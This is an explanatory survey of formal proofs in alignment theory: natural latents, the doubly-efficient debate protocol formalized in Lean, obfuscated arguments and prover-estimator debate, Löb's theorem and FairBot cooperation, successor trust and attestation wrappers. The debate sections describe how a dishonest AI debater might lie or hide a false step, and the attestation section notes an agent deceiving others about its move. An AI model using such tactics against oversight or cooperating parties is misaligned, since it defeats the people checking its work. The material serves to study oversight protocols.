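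With three sources, information can be weakly redundant without being strongly redundant. Suppose three people each see a different pair of three tossed coins. Any two of them together know all three results, so the full set of results is weakly redundant. It isn't strongly redundant, because each person alone is missing a coin. An alignment researcher who wants a concept that an AI system could learn from any one of several sources therefore needs strong redundancy.

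The researcher had read the formal statement and definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that the theorem covered weak redundancy when he had meant strong. He called the oversight embarrassing. He later updated the project with proofs for both conditions and everything between them.

This error is more worrying than the mismatch over 698, because the proof was complete, the definitions were sensible, and someone who knew the subject had checked them. Comparator would not have helped, since whoever wrote the target file could easily have made the same choice. The first theorem had been proved for the two-variable case, where there was no choice to make, so the earlier work would not have drawn attention to it. He did notice the error soon, though, and the formal statement specified exactly which variables had to determine the latent, so there was no room for argument about what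 he had proved.

### A proof that nobody has learned much from

Lorell described the proof as unfit for "even impolite human company". One reader asked why such a simple statement should need such an ugly argument. The reader suggested that a missing theory might make the proof short, in which case the Lean code might contain hints of that theory. Alternatively, the statement itself might be unnatural and have only unnatural proofs. Lorell said he had no idea. He hoped a simpler proof would bring some insight, and he thought the existing one might already contain some he hadn't looked for.

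He is chasing smaller constants because a proof whose constant is far above the true value probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem holds. If the true value of C is about 2, a proof that gives 500 must be very loose somewhere. A proof that gets close to the true value can't be very loose anywhere, so each of its steps should be nearly exact for the worst distributions. The researcher who gave up on Claude Fable seems to agree, since he promised that if anyone reached a small constant, he would spend however long it took to understand the proof.

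This hope is reasonable, but it may not work out. In the special case of two fair coins, which Gillen and Harwood solved, the best latent comes from a polynomial of degree six whose coefficients are themselves polynomials of degree four. The exact answer for all distributions may be no more enlightening. A language model told to lower a bound can also do so by dividing the problem into more and more cases. So far the bound has fallen from 1771 to 96, and nobody has reported a new idea about natural latents as a result.

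The searches from below also showed that, for two fair coins, the ratio is worst where the constant and the copy are equally good. In other words, a random latent has the greatest advantage when it's unclear whether the two coins share a concept worth naming. Because this idea is easy to understand, a proof built around it might be too.

A more practical gap is that the theorem guarantees that a good Γ exists without giving a way to find it. A computer can try every possibility in small cases, since two binary variables have only 15 essentially different functions. But there are 21,147 for two variables with three values each, and more than 10 billion for two with four values each. Searching the possible concepts of a neural network this way would be infeasible. Lorell would very much like a constructive proof, one that shows how to build Γ, and a human-readable argument would be more likely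 to provide it.

Even so, the theorem restores the support that Wentworth and Lorell's plan lost when the earlier proof failed. They had planned to drop stochastic latents almost entirely and work with deterministic ones, which are easier to reason about. According to their 2025 post, stochastic latents are easier to detect in data because a researcher can look for three variables that each mediate between the other two. With the theorem, they can detect a stochastic latent and know that a deterministic one also exists, although the constant of 96 makes the guarantee weak unless the stochastic errors are very small.

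By the time the proof arrived, the field's interest had partly moved on. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the research programme behind natural latents, calls them a major foothold, and perhaps the only rigorous one, on the problem of how different minds come to share concepts. It adds that the main focus is now finding the next foothold, which is still wide open. One participant in the effort to extend Lorell's theorem said he had used a great many tokens on the problem, though not much of his own time, and had not thought it especially important to the larger programme.

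## A debate protocol proved correct in Lean

In November 2023, Geoffrey Irving, then at Google DeepMind and now at an organization called Resolution, wrote a Lean proof of a theorem about training AI systems through debate, mainly to learn the language. He had already worked out the theorem with two colleagues, whereas Lorell's proof came from language models and nobody has yet explained why it works.

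Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a contract drafted by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but lawyers can't read every draft a model produces during training. In a debate, a rival model reads the whole draft and points to one passage, and a person checks only that passage.

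Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it could, in principle, settle very hard questions with a judge of limited ability. But their proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. With real debaters, a lie might take little computation to tell but far too much to refute. The 2023 theorem limits the computation needed by the honest debater as well as the judge, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of debate "doubly efficient".

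### What the theorem promises

The theorem is about a T-step procedure M that someone could write in ordinary language, such as instructions for reviewing research on caffeine and learning. Some steps are mechanical, and others require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Because people disagree about such things, the theorem represents human judgement as a stochastic oracle O, a black box that returns yes to each yes-or-no question with a fixed probability. If three quarters of people would see a flaw, the oracle returns yes three quarters of the time.

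The right answer to the whole question is yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. Running M directly could take T human judgements. Debaters instead predict what people would say at each step, and the judge asks real people about at most one step.

Small errors in the predictions can add up. Suppose M approves a contract only if people approve each of its 1,000 clauses. If they are certain to approve every clause, the contract passes. If the probability for each clause drops to 99.9%, the contract passes only 37% of the time. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz at O, which means that for every other oracle O′ and every input,

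|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

The contract procedure needs K = 1,000. A majority vote over 1,001 questions, each with a 90% chance of yes, has a K between 2 and 3, because every probability would have to fall by about 40 percentage points to change the result.

If M is K-Lipschitz, the protocol has two properties:

- Completeness: when the right answer is yes, an honest first debater gets a yes from the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does.
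- Soundness: when the right answer is no, an honest second debater keeps the probability of a yes to at most 2/5, whatever the opponent does.

The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can make mistakes arbitrarily rare. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to K²T log T, and the number of human judgements in proportion to K², so a longer procedure needs no more judgements if K stays fixed. Debate saves judgements only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, so it doesn't help with the contract procedure.

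### A debate over three studies

Suppose a procedure asks about each of three studies, "Is this good evidence that caffeine helps students learn?", and answers yes if at least two get a yes. If people would say yes to the first study 90% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, the chance of at least two yeses is 25.4%, so the right answer is no.

Alice, the first debater, wants a yes anyway. She begins by accurately stating a probability of 0.9 for the first study. She and Bob, her opponent, then toss a biased coin to choose the answer. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If they pick 0.35 and 0.81, the result is 0.16, which is below 0.9, so the answer for the first study is yes. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

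For the second study, Alice states 0.75 instead of 0.2. If Bob always let this pass, the chance of a final yes would rise to 70.5%. But Bob has made his own estimate, and he stops the debate. The judge asks many people the question about the second study, and about 20% say yes. Alice's figure is far off, so Bob wins.

She could instead shift every estimate slightly. For this procedure K = 2 is enough, and the paper sets a number d to 150K, or 300. Bob challenges any figure that differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), which is a sixth of a percentage point. Errors he doesn't challenge are almost certainly smaller than 1/d, so by the Lipschitz condition they move the final probability by less than K/d, or 1/150. The proof adds 1/25 and 1/50 for the chance that an unlucky sample misleads Bob or the judge. The total is 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

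Detecting such small differences takes many answers. The paper's formula for the judge's sample size, 192d² ln 100, gives about 80 million human answers for a debate over three studies, and 20 million even with K = 1. The number doesn't grow with T, so debate would still save effort on a long enough procedure, but no one could run the protocol with these constants. The constants are also larger than necessary. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would alone cut the sample to a sixth.

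### What the Lean proof covers

Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in Lean's package index, identifies the formalized result as the paper's main theorem about stochastic oracles. The Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of times each player queries the oracle. It doesn't cover memory use or the time that mechanical steps take. With names simplified and definitions left out, the correctness statement has roughly this shape:

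```lean
theorem debate_correct (h : Lipschitz o t K) :
    (Yes o t → ∀ bob, 3/5 ≤ probYes o (debate honestAlice bob judge t)) ∧
    (No o t → ∀ alice, probYes o (debate alice honestBob judge t) ≤ 2/5)
```

The symbol `∀` marks the player who may cheat, Bob in the first case and Alice in the second. The judge cannot cheat in either case.

To know what the theorem means, a reader has to trust the definitions in four files. These cover probability distributions, computations that query oracles, the Lipschitz condition, and the protocol with its honest players. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) explains some of his choices. His probability distributions allow only finitely many outcomes, so he didn't have to keep proving that averages exist. A computation can query an oracle but can't look inside it, so Lean can count the queries.

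Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" in the announcement meant marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success, that they only needed to exceed 1/2, and that his wording had been "pretty lazy". The paper gives soundness as 2/5 because it uses the judge's probability of failure instead. Both conventions are fairly common, and the formal statement makes clear which one it uses.

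The Lean protocol differs from the paper's in a few ways. It tosses the biased coin itself, so the proof assumes fair randomness and doesn't cover the debaters' method of producing it. Its Lipschitz condition holds more things fixed and lets only the altered oracle vary, which makes the theorem slightly stronger, according to the project page. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". This advice is the closest thing to a correction in either the paper or the project page. Neither reports a mistake uncovered by the formalization or mentions any help from AI. Irving called the theorem fairly simple, thanked Eric Wieser for reviewing the code, and took responsibility for any inelegant proofs.

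### A gap in the written proof

The proof on paper has a gap, which the Lean version appears to avoid. Suppose a procedure asks people the same question eight million times, and each answer has a 50% chance of being yes. The procedure outputs yes only if the first four million answers contain over 2,000 more yeses than the last four million. That happens about 8% of the time, so the right answer is no. Changing the probability of a yes affects both halves equally, so it can't make the procedure output yes more often. The procedure therefore easily meets the paper's Lipschitz condition with K = 1.

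Suppose Alice states 50.1% for each of the first four million answers and 49.9% for the rest. With K = 1, Bob challenges only errors of a third of a percentage point or more, so he challenges none of these. The first half then contains about 8,000 more yeses than the second, and the debate ends in a yes more than 99.9% of the time. Bob couldn't have won by challenging her, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is within the judge's tolerance.

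The written proof fails where it replaces O with an oracle that matches Alice's probabilities, because Alice can give two different probabilities for the same question and no oracle can match both. The repair lets the oracles in the Lipschitz condition give probabilities that depend on all the earlier answers. K for this procedure is then over 900, so Bob has to challenge far smaller errors.

In the code Irving posted, each player receives the full list of earlier answers at every step, so the same question asked at two steps counts as two different queries. This has the same effect as the repair. The project page doesn't list this design among the differences from the paper, and Irving may have chosen it only because it was simpler to write.

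### Which assumptions are about the world

Finding K is a mathematical problem once somebody has written out the procedure and knows how people would answer each question. K depends on those answers as well as on the procedure. The majority vote over 1,001 questions has a small K because 90% of people agree on each question. If people were evenly split on each one, K would be at least 25.

The other assumptions are mostly claims about the world. The judge in the theorem is a fixed program that samples people's answers fairly and compares the result with Alice's figure. Real judges get tired, and whoever runs the training has to choose them well. The honest debaters query the oracle directly, and this access represents an AI system's ability to predict what people would say. With K = 1, the paper's proof requires an honest Alice to predict each probability to within a tenth of a percentage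 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overstate what AI systems can do.

The theorem also defines the right answer as whatever the procedure would output using human judgement. If 90% of people wrongly trust a bad study, 0.9 is the correct figure for Alice to state, and a debate that reaches a false conclusion because of that trust still counts as a success. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list fallible judges as an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* narrows the problem by leaving out value judgements and covering only questions about AI research.

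The theorem shows that honest debaters can win most of the time, but only experiments can show whether training would find their strategy.

### Lies that neither debater can locate

The assumption that has caused the most trouble is that the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may solve a problem with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that people could follow might be as long as all the text the system was trained on. The theorem still holds in that case, but T is so large that nobody could run the debate.

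A recursive debate seems to avoid this. Alice states her argument in large steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice breaks that one into smaller steps. They continue until they reach something a person can judge. If the argument has 1,000 large steps, each made of 1,000 small ones, Alice writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

But Alice can choose steps so that even she doesn't know which one is false. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large secret primes. Bob can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into a million intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob picks an interval at random, he has at most a two in a million chance of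 exposing her.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose outside number theory, in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one remedy, in which Bob multiplies two primes he knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she pretends to know where its factors are, he can prove her wrong. A commenter objected that she could answer "I don't know", and the respondent conceded that nobody yet knew how to make the protocol work.

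*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the protocol so that Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the prime number example, Bob could give every interval about a one in a million chance of containing a factor. Alice can't name an interval where he is clearly mistaken, so her argument fails.

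Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the true ones, and the paper proves that he can do this with not much more computation than she uses. Irving had formalized a result of this kind in Lean a month earlier. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) describes a theorem guaranteeing that there is a small predictor whose predictions a given set of tests can't distinguish from reality, however hard reality is to compute.

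Bob can also defeat some true arguments in this way. If the number were prime, an honest Alice who listed a million empty intervals would still lose, because Bob's tiny doubts about them would add up to about one expected factor. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. For a prime, she would do better to give a short certificate that the number is prime, which mathematicians know how to write. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as making the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest Bob can still beat a false argument.

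It is unclear whether the true claims that people most need to check have stable arguments. It is sensible to distrust a conclusion about caffeine that depends on the exact combination of many rough judgements. But a long computer program can be correct and still depend on every one of its lines, and a case for its safety may not always have a stable form. A proof assistant could confirm that the protocol works whenever a stable argument exists, but it can't be used to determine how often one does.

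Stability was also hard to define correctly. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition used the conditional probability that a subclaim is true given others, instead of its overall probability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition. An attempt to formalize the first proof would probably have got stuck on the same error.

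Similar conditions appear in other work on supervising AI systems. *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that interacts with a person. Its guarantees cover computations that tolerate a little false information or draw on sources with a strong mathematical structure.

Experiments have begun to test the assumptions about training and judges. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and found misaligned incentives even though the rewards were carefully designed to follow the theory. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* had a weaker model judge debates on code and logic problems. Debate outperformed the baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

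## Agents that reason about proofs: Löb's theorem and cooperation

The debate theorem concerns what two agents will do. Alignment theorists have also studied agents that search for such proofs and act on what they find. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that two such agents can cooperate where standard game theory predicts they won't. It also implies that an agent can't prove in general that a successor using the same proof system will be right.

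### A program that cooperates if it finds a proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One strategy, which researchers have proposed several times since the 1980s, is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself. This is safe but brittle, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another one, without end.

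*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

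FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is harder to see. Each copy is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

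### Deriving Löb's theorem

Write □P for the statement "the system proves P". Löb's theorem says that if a system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if 1 = 0 is provable, then 1 = 0 is true" also proves 1 = 0. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove 1 = 0, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. These limits are surprising because we would expect a reliable system to be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any P, including false ones.

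The derivation uses three rules about □:

- If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), so it knows that proofs can be combined.
- The system proves □A → □□A, so it knows that the first rule holds.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself and says "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods supply such a sentence, in the sense that the system proves L is equivalent to □L → P. The system can then prove each of these lines:

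| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | What L says |
| 2 | □L → (□□L → □P) | First rule on line 1, then the second rule twice |
| 3 | □L → □□L | Third rule |
| 4 | □L → □P | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | The assumption of the theorem |
| 6 | □L → P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | L | Line 6 is what L says |
| 8 | □L | First rule on line 7 |
| 9 | P | Lines 6 and 8 |

The three rules are assumptions about how the system describes its own proofs, and some descriptions break the rules. In a talk on the theorem, Bailitis recalls Georg Kreisel's 1953 finding that whether the system proves a sentence asserting its own provability depends on the formula used for "provable". Löb showed that the system does prove the sentence if the formula meets stronger conditions.

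### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent will. Here the opponent is also FairBot, so □P → P follows from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The programs don't have to be identical. Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and both programs cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem again, "A and B" is provable and both programs do cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that this works between FairBots written in different programming languages, and even between some that use different axioms.

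Whether a program cooperates with its copy depends on what it tries to prove. Consider a program that seems more trusting than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Let Q be "this program defects against its copy". The code gives □Q → Q, so Q is provable by Löb's theorem, and the two copies defect. For both programs, Löb's theorem implies that the copies take whichever action the program takes on finding a proof, which for FairBot is cooperation.

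FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues improve on it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. It has to look for the extra proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against a constant defector when there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and ordinary arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists.

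A computer can work out any match between agents like these, whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. Two members of the team wrote a program that did this and used it to check the paper's results. No such agent is best against every opponent, because for any two that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

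Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Real agents can't count on seeing each other's true source code, and the search for a proof could take impossibly long.

### What the Agda formalization had to assume

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) formalizes the theorem three times in Agda, a proof assistant that, like Lean, treats statements as types. Each version uses different assumptions about self-reference.

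The shortest version takes 12 lines. It defines a tiny formal language in which Löb's theorem is a built-in rule, then interprets every expression of that language in Agda. This shows that adding the rule can't cause a contradiction unless Agda already contains one. Löb's theorem is therefore safe to assume in a wide range of languages, but this version doesn't derive it.

A longer version, of about a hundred lines, does derive it, but assumes that the language contains quines, programs that produce their own source code. A quine supplies the self-referring sentence L, and the rest of the proof closely follows the table above. The last version, whose code is in the supplementary files, builds the quine from a simpler operation that puts an expression in quotation marks so that the language can refer to it. This version still assumes the quoting operation, and Gross and colleagues leave its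 construction from the ordinary rules of type theory to later work.

The paper also defines programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each takes its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a statement that is true if the program cooperates. Playing an actual game would also require a search for a proof of that statement, which the paper leaves out. The paper proves that the constant cooperator cooperates and the constant defector defects, but leaves FairBot's cooperation with itself as an exercise. An appendix proves that two FairBots cooperate, but in a simpler language that has Löb's theorem as a built-in rule and no general definition of a player.

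With the same shortcut, the core of the argument takes one line in Lean:

```lean
theorem fairbot_cooperates {Sentence : Type} (Provable : Sentence → Prop)
    (box : Sentence → Sentence) (imp : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence)
    (loeb : ∀ p, Provable (imp (box p) p) → Provable p)
    (coop : Sentence) (fair : Provable (imp (box coop) coop)) :
    Provable coop :=
  loeb coop fair
```

The theorem is correct, but it takes nearly everything interesting about FairBot as a hypothesis. `loeb` is Löb's theorem, `fair` is the claim about FairBot's code, and nothing connects `coop` to a program. `#print axioms` would not show any of this, because it lists axioms, and `loeb` and `fair` are hypotheses.

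### When the search has to stop

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it has to stop at some point. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with the right parameters all the results in their paper would also hold for programs with limited searches. Two years later Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated this as an open question and supplied a proof.

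Critch's FairBot looks only at proofs of up to k characters. □ₖP means that the system has a proof of P with at most k characters. The new theorem is about a statement p(k) that depends on k. If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold. The full theorem is more general and allows proof-length limits that grow much more slowly than k.

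For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. The derivation is nearly the same as in the table, but each □ now has a limit, and the proof the agents need must fit within k characters. It does for large k, because a single argument of fixed length covers every k. Applying it to a particular k only adds a line containing that number, which takes few digits (10¹⁰⁰ has 333 in binary). Some steps also require proving that a shorter proof exists, which adds length. Critch expects the added length to be roughly proportional to that of the shorter proof in a well-designed system. The full proof then grows like the logarithm of k, so it stays within the limit once k is large enough.

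Critch's result also covers agents that don't share FairBot's code, provided each one cooperates when it has a proof that the other will, and its proof-length limit increases with the length of the other's code. If the proportional estimate is right, raising the limit by 7ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent whose code is ℓ characters long.

Critch's result answers the objection that FairBot needs unlimited proofs, but it doesn't make FairBot practical. Critch gives no number for the threshold. Limiting proof length also does little to limit search time, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 characters. The proof of the result requires careful accounting of proof lengths, and one of its basic rules has only a sketched proof. A proof assistant would be well suited to checking that accounting.

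A language model that is good at finding proofs could not directly replace the exhaustive search. Löb's argument needs the premise that FairBot cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists, which is false if the search can miss proofs. FairBot could try likely proofs first and fall back on the exhaustive search, which would make it fast against opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove. But against a defector, it would still have to check every possible proof before defecting.

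Later work often keeps to the idealized setting. For example, the 2025 paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* sets no limit on proof length when it derives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It first wants to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. For every action a, it would need to prove "if the system proves that a is safe, then a is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to settle every decision in advance, which would make the successor's judgement unnecessary.

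An agent can trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. But if each successor builds another in the same way, the proof system has to get weaker with every generation.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the replacement mechanism never changes, verifying it once is enough. The hard case is an update that changes the mechanism itself, including the part that checks proofs.

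Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for a logic called HOL. Kumar and others had already written a formal description of HOL inside HOL, and had proved that whatever this inner copy proves is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a model in which statements mean the same in the inner copy as they do outside it. Their software takes a statement and produces a theorem of the form "if the inner copy proves this statement, then it is true".

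Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the outer system includes an assumption that the inner one lacks, namely that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory, and the usual axioms don't prove that one exists. Without this assumption, the inner system can't be used to justify the next replacement in the same way.

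To allow repeated replacements, Fallenstein and Kumar assume a series of these cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, t nested cardinals are enough to guarantee Safe(t, v). Trusting that proof requires one more cardinal, so the original system needs t + 1. Installing v also uses one update, so t + 1 cardinals guarantee that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. Both numbers increase by one, and the new version can apply the same reasoning to its own replacement.

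The agent no longer gets weaker in a way that stops it from approving updates, but the original verification now requires assuming enough cardinals for every t. That is a strong assumption, though set theorists commonly study stronger ones. The proof checker Milawa avoids this assumption by using a stricter rule for replacements, accepting a new checker only with a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one can.

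Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-replacing system to future work. They also left safety undefined. `Safe` can stand for any relation between two things, and in their simplest example it means that one number isn't equal to another number plus one. Their result shows how to pass a guarantee of safety from one version to the next, but someone still has to define safety for the operating system.

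### Cooperation without reading source code

Nobody can read a language model's weights and prove how it will play a game, so two Lean papers from 2026 replace proofs about source code with attestations, which are declarations of what an agent will do. In *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), Ondras proves that a wrapper around the agents makes cooperation a good choice in games whose payoffs are ordered like those of a stag hunt.

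In a stag hunt, every player does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst outcome. For example, each of two players might get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. Both may therefore defect out of caution, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

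A simple wrapper with the properties that Ondras proves would ask each agent to attest "cooperate" or "defect". It would cooperate on everyone's behalf if all of them attest "cooperate", and otherwise defect for everyone. With the payoffs above, the first player would then get:

| First player attests | Second attests "cooperate" | Second attests "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | 4 | 2 |
| "Defect" | 2 | 2 |

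Attesting "cooperate" is never worse and sometimes better. Both players attesting "defect" is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone, but both prefer the equilibrium in which they cooperate. Ondras proves these two facts in Lean for every two-player game with the stag hunt's ordering, even when the players' payoffs differ, and for a corresponding class of games with any number of players.

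The mathematics here is much simpler than Löb's theorem. A wrapper that controls everyone's moves would also solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each player prefers the 2 from mutual cooperation to the 1 from mutual defection. The hard part is ensuring that agents do what they attest. If Alice can attest "cooperate" and then defect, Bob may get 0 by attesting "cooperate" instead of the 2 he would have got by attesting "defect". Alice also has a reason to deceive him if she is going to defect anyway, since she gets 3 if he cooperates and 2 if he doesn't.

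Ondras states this requirement as a Lean typeclass called `TrustedOracle`, which is a condition that anyone applying the theorem has to meet. A stripped-down version could look like this:

```lean
class TrustedOracle {Agent : Type} (attests plays : Agent → Prop) : Prop where
  truthful : ∀ a, attests a → plays a
```

The condition is that any agent that attests cooperation does cooperate. The project includes a worked example of an oracle that meets it and another that provably doesn't, so the condition excludes something. But Lean can't establish that the condition holds for a real system of AI agents.

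*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* appears to describe the same formalization, and uses it to illustrate two ways of exposing hidden assumptions. One is an automatic test that runs the axiom report on all 56 declarations and stops the build if the list of axioms changes. The other is to put the assumption that attestations are truthful in a named typeclass. The axiom test alone would miss that assumption for the same reason it would miss `loeb` in the one-line FairBot proof.

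For real agents, Ondras sketches how the attestations might come from secure hardware that certifies which program it is running. That could work if the certified program is the wrapper and the wrapper controls the agent's moves. If the hardware only certifies that a particular language model is running, other agents still don't know whether that model will cooperate.

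## Utility, corrigibility and alignment as formal definitions

The players in these games compared gambles by their average numerical payoff. The usual justification for treating an agent this way is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem starts with an agent that only ranks its options, without attaching numbers to them.

The options are lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Write p ≿ q if the agent considers p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p. The theorem has four conditions:

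- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if p ≻ q, the agent still prefers p after the same chance of a third lottery r is mixed into both.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≿ q exactly when the average of u under p is at least the average under q.

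The proof derives the numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose someone's favourite holiday is Paris and their least favourite is a remote village. Paris gets utility 1 and the village 0. If they would be equally happy with Rome or with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome gets 0.7. They should then choose Rome over a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The theorem places no limits on what the agent wants, so an agent that wants a plague can satisfy all four conditions.

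### The theorem in Lean

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalizes that theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a version in Lean 4 and argues that it exposes assumptions that proofs on paper can leave unstated.

The definitions require the set of outcomes to be finite and nonempty. A lottery is a function from outcomes to real numbers, together with a proof that the numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1. Every mixture includes a proof that its weight is between 0 and 1. Independence also needs a weight above 0, because at 0 both mixtures equal r and the preference for p is lost. Li states independence separately for strict preference and for indifference, and shows that together they give the textbook condition.

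The formalization's error is in the continuity condition. Li requires only that p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, so q can be as good as p, or even p itself. If p and q are both Paris and r is the village, continuity implies that some lottery between Paris and the village is strictly better than Paris. But independence implies that every such lottery is worse than Paris, as Li later proves. The two conditions can hold together only if the agent never strictly prefers anything.

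As printed, the theorem applies only to agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. It is true of them, but proving it takes only a utility function that assigns 0 to every outcome. The problem also shows up in the existence proof, which concludes that the weight on the best outcome is always below 1, although the best outcome should have a utility of exactly 1.

Lean doesn't flag the mistake because the conditions are fields of a structure. This makes them hypotheses about an agent, so `#print axioms` doesn't list them. Trying to prove a sanity-check lemma, that an ordinary utility maximizer meets all the conditions, would have exposed the mistake. Li says he carried out this check for every axiom, but the code he prints covers only independence. For continuity, the proof would have failed at the agent's favourite outcome. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r and handling ties separately fixes the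 mistake.

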